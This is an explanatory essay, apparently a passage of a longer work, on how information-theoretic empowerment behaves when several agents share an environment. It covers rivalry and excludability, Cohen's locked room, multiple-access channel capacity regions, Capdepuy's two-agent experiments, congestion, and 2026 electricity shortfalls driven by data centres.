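# Rivalrous and shared options when several agents seek empowerment

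## What is empowerment, and what makes an option rivalrous?

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence its surroundings in ways it can perceive. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Roughly speaking, an agent that seeks empowerment tries to keep many possible futures within reach. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005, and researchers have since used it as a goal for artificial agents that have no assigned task.

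The first experiments put one agent alone in its world. Adding a second agent raises the question of whether both can have more empowerment or whether one agent's gain reduces the other's. Economists have long asked this question about goods, and philosophers about freedoms.

### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

The definition borrows from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A sender puts a signal into a channel, and a receiver gets a signal out, possibly altered by noise. The mutual information between the two signals is the average number of bits that the received signal provides about the sent one. It depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel's capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by varying those frequencies.

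Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), treat an agent's dealings with its surroundings as a channel of this kind. The agent stands at both ends. It sends by carrying out a sequence of *n* actions, and it receives by reading its own sensors *n* steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*) = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

Here *A* is the action sequence, *S* is the later observation, and the maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could put on its action sequences. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same observation has an empowerment of zero. If it could reliably bring about either of two different observations, its empowerment would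 be one bit.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero, and *H*(*S*) is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*. An agent that can reach 16 cells of a grid has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. With 32 cells it would have 5, since each additional bit corresponds to twice as many reachable states.

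Empowerment depends on how many different outcomes an agent can reach, not on how many action sequences it can choose. On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put has 3,125 different five-step sequences, but these lead to only 61 cells, so its empowerment is about 5.93 bits. Noise lowers empowerment further. If an agent has two buttons, each with its own light, and the wrong light comes on 11 per cent of the time, it still has two actions and two outcomes, but its empowerment drops from one bit to about half a bit.

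Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. An immovable box blocked some paths, and five-step empowerment near it fell as low as 5.86 bits (58 cells). With a box the agent could push, empowerment near it rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. When they removed the pushable box from the agent's sensors, the gain disappeared and empowerment was the same everywhere on the grid. The same object can therefore remove or add options, depending on whether the agent can push it, and an option the agent cannot perceive does not add to its empowerment.

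The formula has no separate term for other agents. Their behavior affects an agent's empowerment through the probabilities that link its actions to its observations, as the box did. A second agent standing in a corridor is an obstacle, while one that carries loads on request is more like the pushable box. In a footnote, Klyubin and colleagues mention the extreme case of a predator that has eaten the agent. Every action then has the same effect, so empowerment is zero.

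### Why build an agent to maximise it

Designers usually direct an artificial agent with a utility function, which scores how good each situation is, but they have to write a new one for each task. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one that would work across different bodies and environments. Their original hypothesis was biological: death is a rare and destructive form of feedback, so evolution might have given organisms a general sense of which situations are good to be in.

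*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), a companion paper, lists the cases that suggested the idea. A bacterium surrounded by sugar can survive longer and reach more places, a chimpanzee with higher status has more choice of mates, and a person with money in the bank has more to choose from. Players of the board game Othello improved once they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Some of these cases are odd choices for a measure tested on solitary agents, because they depend on other agents. A chimpanzee's rank is a positional good, valuable because it places the animal above others, and mobility in Othello matters because there is an opponent.

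Salge and colleagues open with an everyday example. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without working out how owning one would change their lives. Being prepared seems to be valuable in itself, or at least a good proxy for things that are. Salge and colleagues list three attractions of empowerment as a formal version of this idea: an agent can compute it from local knowledge of what its actions do, it applies to any system with sensors and actuators, and it doesn't refer to any particular goal. An agent that maximises empowerment will avoid getting stuck or dying, even if nobody wrote a rule against either.

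The same neutrality limits empowerment's use. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment-seeking agent will not go to the state its designer wants unless that state is highly empowered. Empowerment also does not account for how much an agent's options are worth. In the companion paper's example, an animal living in total darkness gains empowerment if it can produce a flash that its own eyes can see, whether or not the flash is useful. Other formal measures of power do take goals into account. The one Alex Turner calls POWER averages how well an agent could do across a range of goals.

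Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment also measures what an agent could do, whether or not it uses any of its options. This is harmless for a single agent, but it becomes a problem when two agents each count an option that only one of them can take.

### Rivalry and exclusion

Economists have two tests for whether people can share a good. The first is rivalry, which is whether one person's use leaves less for others. Paul Samuelson gave the idea its standard form in 1954, when he described goods for which one individual's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", as quoted in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Public Goods*. The second is excludability, which is whether it is practical to keep others from using the good. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom argued in 1977 that both properties come in degrees, and they added a category that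 the split between private and public goods had left out, for resources that are hard to keep people from using but that use depletes.

In the study of empowerment, the tests apply to options, meaning things an agent can do, rather than to the goods themselves, and they need little change. An option is rivalrous if one agent using or holding it removes or reduces it for another. The table gives an option for each of the four combinations. The cake, the fishery and the lighthouse come from a similar table by Margaret A. McKean.

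| | Others are easy to exclude | Others are hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous | Eating a slice of chocolate cake (private good) | Catching fish in open waters (common-pool good) |
| Non-rivalrous | Watching a film in a half-empty cinema (club or toll good) | Steering by a lighthouse beam (public good) |

Rivalry and excludability take options away in different ways. A fisherman who lands a fish leaves one fewer for everyone else. A cinema owner who turns someone away from a half-empty showing uses nothing up, but that person still can't see the film. An agent's loss of options therefore doesn't show that the options were rivalrous, since someone may have blocked access to an option that could have stayed open without leaving anyone worse off.

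Rivalry also depends on the time span considered. McKean puts an "environmental sink", such as air or water that carries off waste, in two cells of her table. At a given instant it is a pure public good, since one factory's smoke does not stop another factory from emitting. Over time it is a common-pool good, because the sink fills up. Empowerment is measured over a set number of steps, *n*, so two agents that don't hinder each other at five steps could be serious rivals at five thousand.

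### Cohen's locked room

Each member of a group can have options that the group as a whole lacks. The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated this in 1983 with a case in which ten people are in a room with one heavy locked door and a single key. Anyone can pick up the key and leave, but the door will let only one person through before it shuts for good. Nobody goes, and each of the ten is free to leave in the sense that no one would stop them. Cohen concluded that they are nevertheless collectively unfree. He thought the same of workers under capitalism, any one of whom can perhaps leave the working class, though they cannot all do so.

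Andreas Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares Cohen's room, which he calls Prison, with a second room, Prison*, where everyone can leave one after another. Each person in both rooms is free to leave, so if a group's freedom is just the sum of its members' freedoms, the two groups are equally free, which hardly anyone will accept.

Neither Cohen nor Schmidt counts in bits, but it is easily done. Let each prisoner perceive only whether they themselves are inside or outside. While the other nine sit still, each can bring about either result, so each has one bit of empowerment, and the ten together have ten bits in both rooms. Ten bits correspond to 1,024 combinations of who is in and who is out. In Prison* the group really can produce all 1,024. In Cohen's room it can produce eleven: everybody inside, or any one of the ten outside. That is about 3.5 bits. The individually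 reachable futures are the same in both rooms, and the jointly reachable ones differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Adding up what each could do alone credits Cohen's prisoners with options that they do not have as a group. (For two agents acting on one environment, information theory has an exact tool for the joint question, the capacity region, which is the set of pairs of information rates that both can have at once.)

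An obvious fix is to credit an agent only with options that stay open when the others use theirs too. Schmidt discusses this requirement as "compossibility" and thinks it goes too far. He borrows John Gray's argument that a telephone network cannot carry everyone's call at once, yet nobody concludes that its subscribers are unfree. The objection seems right about freedom, but the network also has fewer joint futures than its subscribers' separate options would suggest. This shortfall affects each caller very little because the calls seldom conflict.

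Schmidt still adds up individual freedoms but changes what goes into the sum. On the republican view of freedom, which Philip Pettit has done most to develop, a person is less free when somebody else has unchecked power to take their options away, even if that power is never used. Each prisoner in Cohen's room holds such power over nine others. A telephone subscriber holds almost none, since blocking a call would take a crowd acting together. Schmidt also reports a competing answer from Matthew Kramer. A person moved from Prison* to Prison loses the option of leaving without trapping anyone and gains the option of leaving and trapping nine people. On Kramer's account, the loss outweighs the gain because the first option is worth more. Schmidt argues that this account is incomplete because it captures what a prisoner's leaving would do to the others, but not how far that prisoner's own freedom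 depends on what the others decide.

Neither answer applies directly to empowerment. Empowerment does not weigh the worth of options, so it cannot capture Kramer's difference in quality. It also misses Schmidt's point if it is computed from what the others actually do. Cohen stipulates that nobody leaves, and on that assumption each prisoner keeps a full bit of empowerment for as long as the situation lasts, just as in the harmless room. If we assume instead that another prisoner takes the key at the first step, the figure is zero. A figure for one agent's empowerment among others therefore means little without an assumption about how the others behave.

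### Scarce, rivalrous and constant-sum

A resource can be scarce, an option can be rivalrous, and payoffs can be constant-sum. None of these properties implies either of the others, but people who argue about competition for power tend to conflate them.

A resource is scarce when there is less of it than people want. Apples in an orchard with more fruit than people want are not scarce, but they are rivalrous, since nobody can eat an apple that someone else has eaten. A treatment for a rare disease may be scarce in that only one hospital knows how to carry it out, but the knowledge is still non-rivalrous, since teaching it to a second hospital doesn't reduce the first hospital's ability to cure patients.

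Constant-sum is the strongest of the three claims and probably the one that people misuse most. In game theory, a constant-sum game is one whose payoffs add up to the same total however the players act. Abram Demski, in *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, points out that these payoffs are utilities, which express how much each player prefers one outcome to another, and not amounts of money, power or property. So theft need not be constant-sum even though it only moves property from one owner to another, because a stolen coat may matter far more to the owner than to the thief. Similarly, an election only moves power, but it need not be constant-sum either, because it can leave a country better or worse governed.

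Demski also questions whether the sum of the players' payoffs is meaningful. Multiplying all of one player's utilities by a positive number leaves that player's preferences unchanged, but it can change the sum. In matching pennies, Alice wins 1 if two coins match and Bob wins 1 if they differ, so the total is always 1. If Alice's payoffs are multiplied by 100, the total is 100 or 1 depending on the coins, though the game is the same. Under either scaling, no outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other, and Demski proposes calling such games "completely adversarial". People discussing the post favour the more modest phrase "zero-sum in" something. Even if politics is zero-sum in seats, it doesn't follow that one should treat every harm to the other side as a gain, which is the inference Demski most wants to block.

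Cohen's room is not a completely adversarial game, even though its one exit is as rivalrous as an option can be. If the prisoners want to get out and do not begrudge each other's escape, one person leaving is better for that person than nobody leaving, and no worse for the other nine, who would have stayed inside anyway.

The hard case is a pair of agents that want only their own empowerment, because their utilities and options then coincide. Let two such agents divide 16 cells, with each able to reach every cell on its own side and none on the other. The division is constant-sum in cells but not in bits. An even split gives each agent 3 bits, 6 in all, while a 15-to-1 split gives one agent 3.9 bits and the other none. Every cell that one gains the other still loses, so they are opposed over where to put the border. But suppose that if they can't agree on a border they fight, each is equally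 likely to win, and the winner gets 15 cells. Each can then expect about 1.95 bits from fighting and 3 from the even split, so both prefer the split. Demski makes the general point that once chance enters, only games whose outcomes lie on a straight line remain completely adversarial. Here the outcomes lie on a curve because empowerment is defined with a logarithm.

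## When must one agent's gain in reachable futures be another's loss?

The way their door works is the only reason Cohen's prisoners have fewer options as a group than their separate options suggest. Whether options are rivalrous therefore depends on how the environment combines the agents' actions. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012) studied this question for two agents in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, using mathematics that information theorists had developed for transmitters sharing one receiver.

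### Two agents acting on one environment

In their model, agents A and B act at the same time, and their actions together determine the probabilities for the environment's next state, R. The probability of state r after actions a and b is p(r | a, b). Communication engineers call this a multiple-access channel, a typical example being a mast that receives signals from several phones at once.

Information about either agent's action reaches the sensors only through the environment, so no sensor can pick up more of it than R contains. Capdepuy and colleagues therefore drop the sensors from the model and let both agents see R in full. They also start the environment in the same state every time and study a single step.

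A single agent's capacity is one number. For two agents it is a set of pairs of numbers, the capacity region. Each pair (R_A, R_B) gives the bits per step that A and B can have at the same time. (These rates are not the state R, despite the letter.) Three inequalities mark out the region:

R_A ≤ I(A; R | B)

R_B ≤ I(B; R | A)

R_A + R_B ≤ I(A, B; R)

The first inequality limits A's bits to the information that the state provides about A's action to an observer who already knows B's action, so uncertainty about B's action does not lower the limit. The second does the same for B. The third limits the agents' combined bits to the information that the state provides about both actions together. As *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019) makes explicit, these limits are for agents that choose independently, so that A's action gives no information about B's. Each choice of how often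 the agents use each action has its own three limits. The full region also contains all the mixtures, which agents can reach by alternating between these choices.

### Three screens

Suppose two agents each have one button they can press or leave alone, and their environment is a screen both can see. The agents stay the same and only the screen changes.

The first screen has two lamps, one for each button, so it has four possible displays, each of which shows both agents' choices. The agents' options are not rivalrous, because each agent can have 1 bit whatever the other does, and together they can have 2.

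The second screen shows 0, 1 or 2, the number of buttons the agents pressed. An observer who knows what B did can subtract it to get A's choice, so each agent's own limit is still 1 bit. But an observer who sees only a 1 can't tell who pressed. If each agent independently presses half the time, 0, 1 and 2 appear with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which amounts to 1.5 bits. That is the most that independent agents can achieve together, so if A has its full bit, B can have at most half a bit.

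The third screen is a single lamp that lights when the two agents' choices differ. Either agent can still have 1 bit, since an observer who knows B's choice can work out A's from the lamp. But the lamp has only two states, so the two agents together can have at most 1 bit.

The individual limits assume an observer who knows the other agent's action, but an agent acting at the same moment usually does not know it. Suppose each agent presses at random half the time, without knowing what the other did. With two lamps, this makes no difference. At the counter, a "0" or a "2" shows what A chose and a "1" gives no information about it, so A has half a bit, and so does B. With the single lamp, each agent has zero bits, because the lamp lights half the time whatever that agent does, even though the two actions together fully determine it.

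| What the screen shows | Possible displays | Most for one agent (bits) | Most for both together (bits) | Each agent's bits when both press at random, unaware of the other's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The number pressed | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether the choices differ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unaware agents can do slightly better than half a bit each at the counter. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, the doctoral thesis behind the later paper, found about 0.52 bits each in a numerical search. The agents can achieve this if one presses about 72 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent. A "1" is then less ambiguous, because it usually means that the agent that presses more often did so.

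### A ceiling on the total

The three screens follow a general rule. Capdepuy's thesis splits the information that the pair puts into the environment into four parts:

I(A, B; R) = I(A; R) + I(B; R) − I(A; B) + I(A; B | R)

The first two terms on the right are what each agent contributes by itself, as seen by an observer who does not know the other's action. The third, I(A; B), measures how strongly the agents' actions are correlated and is zero for independent agents. The remaining term, I(A; B | R), is the information that the state provides only about the combination of the two actions. For instance, when the single lamp is dark, an observer learns that the agents did the same thing but not what either did. For agents pressing at random, the sums are 2 = 1 + 1 + 0 with two lamps, 1.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 at the counter and 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 with the single lamp.

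Mutual information is never negative, so dropping the combination term can only make the right-hand side smaller. The information that the state provides cannot exceed the uncertainty about the state, and this is largest when all the states are equally likely. For independent actions, therefore,

I(A; R) + I(B; R) ≤ I(A, B; R) ≤ log₂ N

where N is the number of states of the environment that the agents can tell apart. Two independent agents in an environment with eight distinguishable states can never have more than 3 bits between them in a single step, however clever they are.

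This ceiling applies to the empowerment agents have while both use their options, not to what each could do if the other kept still. With the single lamp, each agent has 1 bit of empowerment if we assume the other does nothing, which makes 2 bits in a world with two states. Cohen's prisoners reach ten bits in the same way. The ceiling does apply if each agent's button frequencies are the best reply to the other's, because both figures then come from the same pair of behaviours. In one such pair for the single lamp, A presses at random while B keeps still, which gives A 1 bit and B nothing. In another, both press at random and both have nothing.

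### Where a gain has to be a loss

We can draw the capacity region by plotting A's bits against B's. For the two lamps, it is a square whose far corner is (1, 1). Both agents do best at that point, so neither has to give up bits for the other to gain. For the single lamp, the region is a triangle with a sloping edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For the counter, it is a square with one corner cut off along the line from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1).

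One agent's gain has to be the other's loss only on these sloping edges, where the third inequality binds and every bit A gains is a bit B loses. Everywhere else in the region, at least one agent could gain without the other losing anything, and in the interior both could gain.

The two unaware agents at the counter, with half a bit each, are in the interior of the achievable region. Coding can take them to the edge. Over a long run of presses, B can keep to patterns that an observer can recognise despite A's random pressing. The observer can then subtract B's pattern from the counts to recover A's presses exactly. This gives A 1 bit per press and B half a bit. If they swap roles half the time, each has three quarters of a bit.

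The single lamp is a more extreme case. Two agents that press at random are at (0, 0), as far from the edge as they can be. Neither can gain alone, because nothing A does changes the odds of the lamp lighting while B presses at random. But both can gain by taking turns, with one keeping still while the other presses. Capdepuy found that a shared signal telling them whose turn it is gives each agent half a bit. An agent that has few options among others has therefore not necessarily lost them to another agent, since there may be no agent that has them.

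The edge can also move. Replacing the single lamp with the counter raises the limit for the pair from 1 bit to 1.5, and replacing the counter with two lamps raises it to 2, without either agent giving anything up. Two buttons have only four combinations, so a screen with a million colours would still give the agents only 2 bits. More distinguishable states raise the ceiling, but the agents benefit only if their actions can bring those states about.

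The same is true of territory, on a larger scale. Suppose two agents live in a world of 1,024 cells, have enough steps to reach any cell open to them, and can both see where each of them ends up. If a wall divides the world evenly, each agent can reach 512 cells and has 9 bits of empowerment, for a total of 18. If one agent takes the whole world and pins the other to one spot, the first has 10 bits and the other has none. If there is no wall and both roam without obstructing each other, each has 10 bits, for a total of 20.

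The amount of space is the same in all three arrangements, but the total is 18 bits with the wall, 10 with conquest and 20 with free movement. The total depends on how many joint states the two agents can produce, which is 512 × 512, 1,024 × 1 and 1,024 × 1,024 respectively. The conqueror gains 1 bit and the other agent loses 9 if they start with the wall, while the conqueror gains nothing and the other agent loses 10 if they start with free movement.

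How much rivalry arises because two agents cannot share a cell depends on how crowded the world is. When two agents roam freely over 1,024 cells, a rule against sharing removes only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 joint states, which lowers the ceiling by about 0.0014 bits. With two agents and only two cells, the same rule cuts the joint states from four to two, which lowers the ceiling from two bits to one.

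### Coordinated action

Agents with a shared past could use it to correlate their actions, so independence is a strong assumption. Capdepuy and colleagues compare the total capacity, which is the most information the pair can put into the environment by acting independently, with the joint capacity, which is the most they can put in when their actions may be correlated in any way.

At the counter, the total capacity is 1.5 bits and the joint capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The agents reach the joint capacity by making the ambiguous "1" less common. They both press a third of the time, both hold off a third of the time and differ the rest of the time, so all three numbers are equally likely. This takes very little coordination, since one agent's action provides only about 0.082 bits of information about the other's. The gain in capacity is slightly larger, at about 0.085 bits. Capdepuy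 and colleagues had expected the amount of coordination to be an upper limit on the gain. They do not know why it isn't, but they suggest that the shared information is somehow used twice.

Coordination helps more in other environments. Suppose a screen shows 0 if neither agent presses a button, 1 if both do, and the result of a coin toss if only one does. Agents that act independently can together convey half a bit through the screen, while agents that always act alike can convey a full bit because they never trigger the coin toss.

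To test whether coordination can ever more than double the capacity, Capdepuy and colleagues searched environments with two actions per agent and four states. They restricted probabilities to multiples of a quarter, which gives 35 possible probability distributions over the four states for each pair of actions, and 35⁴ = 1,500,625 environments. Coordination did not more than double the capacity in any of these, or in any they tried with other numbers of actions and states. This finding is numerical. In his thesis, Capdepuy conjectures that the limit holds for the two-action, four-state case but says he could not prove it.

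One agent's gain in reachable futures is not always another's loss. *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment based on a guessing game. Each agent picks a number from a list and guesses the other's number. If both guesses are right, the environment shows the two numbers. Otherwise it shows two random numbers. Coordinated agents always guess right, so with *k* numbers on the list they can together convey log₂ *k*² bits, which grows without limit as the list gets longer.

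To guess right often, independent agents must stick to a few predictable numbers, which leaves them little to communicate. Seshadri and colleagues state that the independent capacity falls to zero as the list grows. This appears to be a mistake, because their own formula for a strategy that wins on a single pair of numbers gives about 1 bit for a long list. One agent can always make the same pick and guess while the other chooses whether to match it, and an observer can nearly always tell which happened. But the independent capacity stays below 1.6 bits however long the list is. Each combination of pick and guess available to one agent wins against exactly one of the other's combinations, which limits how often independent agents can win with varied picks. With only four numbers on the list, coordinated agents can reach 4 bits, more than double that limit.

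It is less clear who benefits from these gains. If two agents always do the same thing, an observer who knows B's action learns nothing further from the screen about A's. The pair controls the full bit jointly, and neither agent can use it for a purpose of its own. Capdepuy and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that the agents coordinate through some common source, such as a signal they both saw earlier, and that we count only information not already in the source. For any given signal the two agents then act independently, so they cannot exceed the total capacity, and averaging over signals doesn't change that. Coordination therefore increases what the pair can do together, but not the sum of what the agents can do separately.

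The signal can let separate agents divide the same total in new ways. For example, it lets two agents take turns at the single lamp. The limit for the pair is 1 bit with or without the signal, but two agents that don't know each other's actions can have half a bit each only if they have the signal.

### Three kinds of environment, and a line of tiles

Capdepuy and colleagues sort environments by how much the agents' actions interfere. In a non-interfering environment, such as the two lamps, each agent controls something separate and coordination is useless. The single lamp is weakly interfering, because coordination leaves the pair's capacity unchanged but lets the agents divide it in new ways. In a strongly interfering environment, such as the counter or the coin-toss screen, the joint capacity is higher than the total capacity, and the pair can reach it only by coordinating.

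They then apply this scheme to two agents on a line of tiles. The agents move simultaneously and cannot occupy the same tile. If one tries to enter a tile that the other is staying on, or if adjacent agents try to move toward each other, neither moves. If both try to enter the same empty tile, each has an even chance of getting it. In one version the agents can only move left or right, and in the other they can also stay put.

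| Starting position | Left or right only: independent and coordinated (bits) | With staying put: independent (bits) | With staying put: coordinated (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

In the first column of results, agents that can only move left or right surprisingly do not interfere at all, even when they are touching and can bump into each other. This is because the collision is itself a recognisable outcome. From the touching position, the four combinations of moves lead to four different arrangements, so an observer can always work out both choices. If neither agent moves, for example, they must have pushed against each other. A physical conflict over a tile therefore need not reduce the number of bits available to the pair, provided the conflict has a result that nothing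 else produces.

This no longer holds if the agents can also stay put. When neither agent moves, both may have stayed, or one may have stayed while the other pushed. Touching agents have nine combinations of actions but only six outcomes, which limits them to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. With two tiles between them, all nine outcomes are distinct, and they have log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Independent agents lose about two thirds of a bit by being next to each other, and moving apart helps them far more than coordinating, which recovers less than a tenth of a bit.

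The extra action left the touching agents better off, with 2.5 bits instead of 2. It made their options partly rivalrous but also gave them more in total, so an environment with more interference can still be better for its agents.

### Beyond a single step

Capdepuy and colleagues say their model leaves out a lot and that it is unclear whether the results apply to other situations. The model has two agents, one time step and a fixed starting state, and both agents see everything. Agents with different sensors would each observe the result differently, a case researchers modelled in 2026 with an interference channel. The restriction to one step probably matters most for rivalry, because it rules out lasting effects, such as occupying a place, using something up or blocking a route for later.

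Capdepuy's thesis partly addresses this question. Its simplest case is a bathroom with room for one. Two agents take turns, and each can either stay where it is or move between inside and outside. While the bathroom is empty, each agent can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. Once B is inside, A can only wait, so it has 0 bits. A has 1 bit whether it is inside or standing outside an empty bathroom, but inside is safer because B can't take that bit away. An agent that cares only about its own empowerment therefore has a reason to go in, even though doing so gains it no bits and leaves the other agent with none.

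If the bathroom is replaced with a well that nobody can climb out of without help, the conflict disappears, since both agents do best by staying out. But if B does fall in, A has no reason to get B out, because A has 1 bit of empowerment either way.

In a more elaborate experiment, Capdepuy gave the environment two states, one in which A has most of the control over what happens next and one in which B has. He assumed that each agent maximises its own empowerment and searched for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of behaviours where neither agent can do better by changing only its own. He found one equilibrium, in which each agent had about 0.06 bits of empowerment, although another pair of behaviours would have given each about 0.15 bits.

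Capdepuy's probabilities show why the agents settle for a total of 0.12 bits of empowerment when they could have 0.30. While the environment is in A's state, B can choose an action that makes A's control more precise but also makes the environment more likely to stay in that state. B prefers the other action, which makes A's control less precise and hastens the return to B's own state, and A does the same to B. Capdepuy describes the scenario as close to a zero-sum game. That fits the struggle over which state the environment is in, but it doesn't fit empowerment, because both agents could gain at once. Neither can bring this about alone, much as in the prisoner's dilemma, which Capdepuy uses to explain the idea of an equilibrium.

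He repeated the search with an environment in which one state is good for both agents and the other is bad for both. This time he found four equilibria, with 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 and 0.50 bits for each agent. The best equilibrium is also the best possible outcome, but agents with no conflict of interest can still end up in the worst one, with about a third as many bits.

In the 2012 paper, Capdepuy and colleagues predict that empowerment-seeking agents will start coordinating spontaneously, because coordination can increase the information that agents put into the environment. The thesis only partly supports this prediction. In its last scenario, two agents climb a mountain with six levels. The top offers the most options, because an agent there can descend to any level. An attempt to climb succeeds 10 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent of the time with the other agent's help.

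When Capdepuy improved the two agents' behaviour together to maximise the sum of their empowerment, the search usually reached 1.55 bits each, with heavy coordination. When he improved each agent's behaviour in turn for its own benefit, the search cycled through solutions such as 0.66 bits each with no coordination and 1.10 bits each with a little. The agents maximised empowerment over only one step, and he suspects this was too short, because an agent that helps the other up benefits only later, when the other helps it in return.

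## How do scarce resources, chokepoints and positional goods take options from others?

Capdepuy's agents share one small environment, and its rules determine how much they interfere with each other. In the wider world, an agent can lose options because others use up or crowd a resource it needs, someone controls a passage it has to go through, or others rank above it when somebody hands out places. More supply helps with a shortage and a second route helps with a chokepoint, but producing more cannot raise everyone's rank.

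### Depletion and congestion

An agent can keep a resource from others by using it up (depletion) or by getting in their way while using it (congestion). The main difference is how long the loss lasts. Burnt fuel is gone for good, while a busy computer is free again as soon as the job ends.

We can calculate the effect of depletion in bits. Suppose two agents on the open grid from Klyubin and colleagues' experiments share a tank of ten litres of fuel, and each step burns one litre. An agent with the whole tank can reach 221 cells in ten steps, so its empowerment is 7.79 bits. If the second agent burns half the tank first, the first agent can reach only 61 cells, and its empowerment falls to 5.93 bits. Its empowerment over five steps is unchanged, because five litres are enough for five steps. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead therefore won't register the loss until the tank is nearly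 empty.

Using a resource takes no options from others if there is more of it than everyone together could use in the time considered, or if it grows back as fast as they use it. In an orchard with more apples than everyone could eat, each apple is still rivalrous, but the option of eating an apple is not, because anyone can pick another one.

Robert Rosenthal introduced the standard model of congestion, now called a congestion game, in 1973. Each player chooses which resources to use, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal proved that every such game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes and nobody can cut their own delay by switching alone. To prove this, he added up the delay one user of a resource would face, the delay two would each face, and so on up to the actual number of users, then summed the results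 over all resources. Whenever a player switches to a quicker option, this total falls by exactly the time that player saves, so the switching has to stop eventually.

The total differs from the players' combined delay, so the equilibrium may be a poor one. Suppose ten agents each have one job to run. On a fast computer, a job takes as many minutes as there are jobs running on it. On a slow computer, a job always takes 10 minutes. If all ten agents choose the fast computer, each waits 10 minutes, and nobody can do better by switching. If five of them moved to the slow computer, they would still wait 10 minutes, but the other five would wait only 5. This better arrangement is unstable because any agent on the slow computer could switch back and wait only 6 minutes. The agents could make it fair, though, by taking turns on the fast computer.

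A delay removes an option when it causes a missed deadline. If each job has to finish within six minutes, six agents can share the fast computer and all finish in time, but if a seventh joins, all seven miss the deadline. Congestion can therefore leave everyone's options intact until use passes a certain level, then remove many of them at once.

### Computing power and electricity

Computing power is mostly subject to congestion. A chip that is fully occupied with one job cannot run another at the same moment, though any number of chips can run copies of the same program. Nobody can store an idle hour of a chip's time for later, so using that hour takes nothing from others unless one of them wanted it. Using computing power takes options from others when demand approaches capacity, and in 2026 the electricity supply is one place where demand has done so.

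PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for more than 67 million people in 13 American states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions to secure enough capacity for a future year, both from generators and from customers who agree to cut their use when supplies are tight. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for 2028/2029 had secured 138,318 megawatts at the highest price the federal regulator allowed. Areas that arrange their own supply added 10,864 megawatts, but the total was still 6,831 megawatts, or about 4 per cent, short of what PJM considers necessary for a reliable supply. The previous auction had also fallen short, by 6,517 megawatts. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM attributed that shortfall to an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and global supply chain problems.

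PJM's requirement includes a reserve on top of expected peak demand, large enough to keep shortages to about one in ten years, so these shortfalls do not mean that data centres have already left other customers without electricity. The previous auction secured a reserve of 14.4 per cent, against a target of 20 per cent. In most hours, a data centre and a hospital can draw on the same grid without affecting each other's supply, but when supply is tightest, a megawatt used by one may be unavailable to the other. The rivalry affects customers earlier through prices, because they pay for scarce capacity whether or not a shortage occurs.

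Data centres compete for electricity regionally, because a surplus in one country is little use to a data centre on another country's grid. World totals therefore understate the rivalry. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That would still be only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity demand.

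More capacity would end the shortage, but capacity grows slowly. PJM's July auction secured only 525 megawatts from new power stations and upgrades to existing ones, according to the American Public Power Association. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory chips and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks, on a timeline that runs to six years. High prices encourage investors to build, and PJM warns in its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) that a price cap can reduce investment and therefore supply.

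Generating capacity, unlike McKean's environmental sink, can become less rivalrous over a longer time span. An agent planning for the next hour has to treat the grid's capacity as fixed, but one planning for the next decade can help to build more.

### A door between two rooms

An agent can also lose options when nothing is used up or crowded. Suppose a one-cell door joins two rooms of 16 cells each. An agent with enough steps can reach all 33 cells, which is 5.04 bits. If another agent locks the door while the first is in one of the rooms, the first can reach only 16 cells, or 4 bits, a loss of about one bit.

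An agent gains no reachable cells by locking the door. If it has a key, it can reach all 33 cells before and after. If it has no key, it also locks itself into a room and loses the same bit. An agent that wants only to reach as many places as possible therefore has no reason to lock the door.

It does have a reason to want control of the lock. Suppose it can work the door by remote control from any cell and can see whether the door is open. It can then reach 65 combinations of its own position and the door's: 32 cells with the door open or shut, plus the doorway, where the door must stay open. That is 6.02 bits, about one more than it had without the remote control. It keeps the extra bit even if it never shuts the door.

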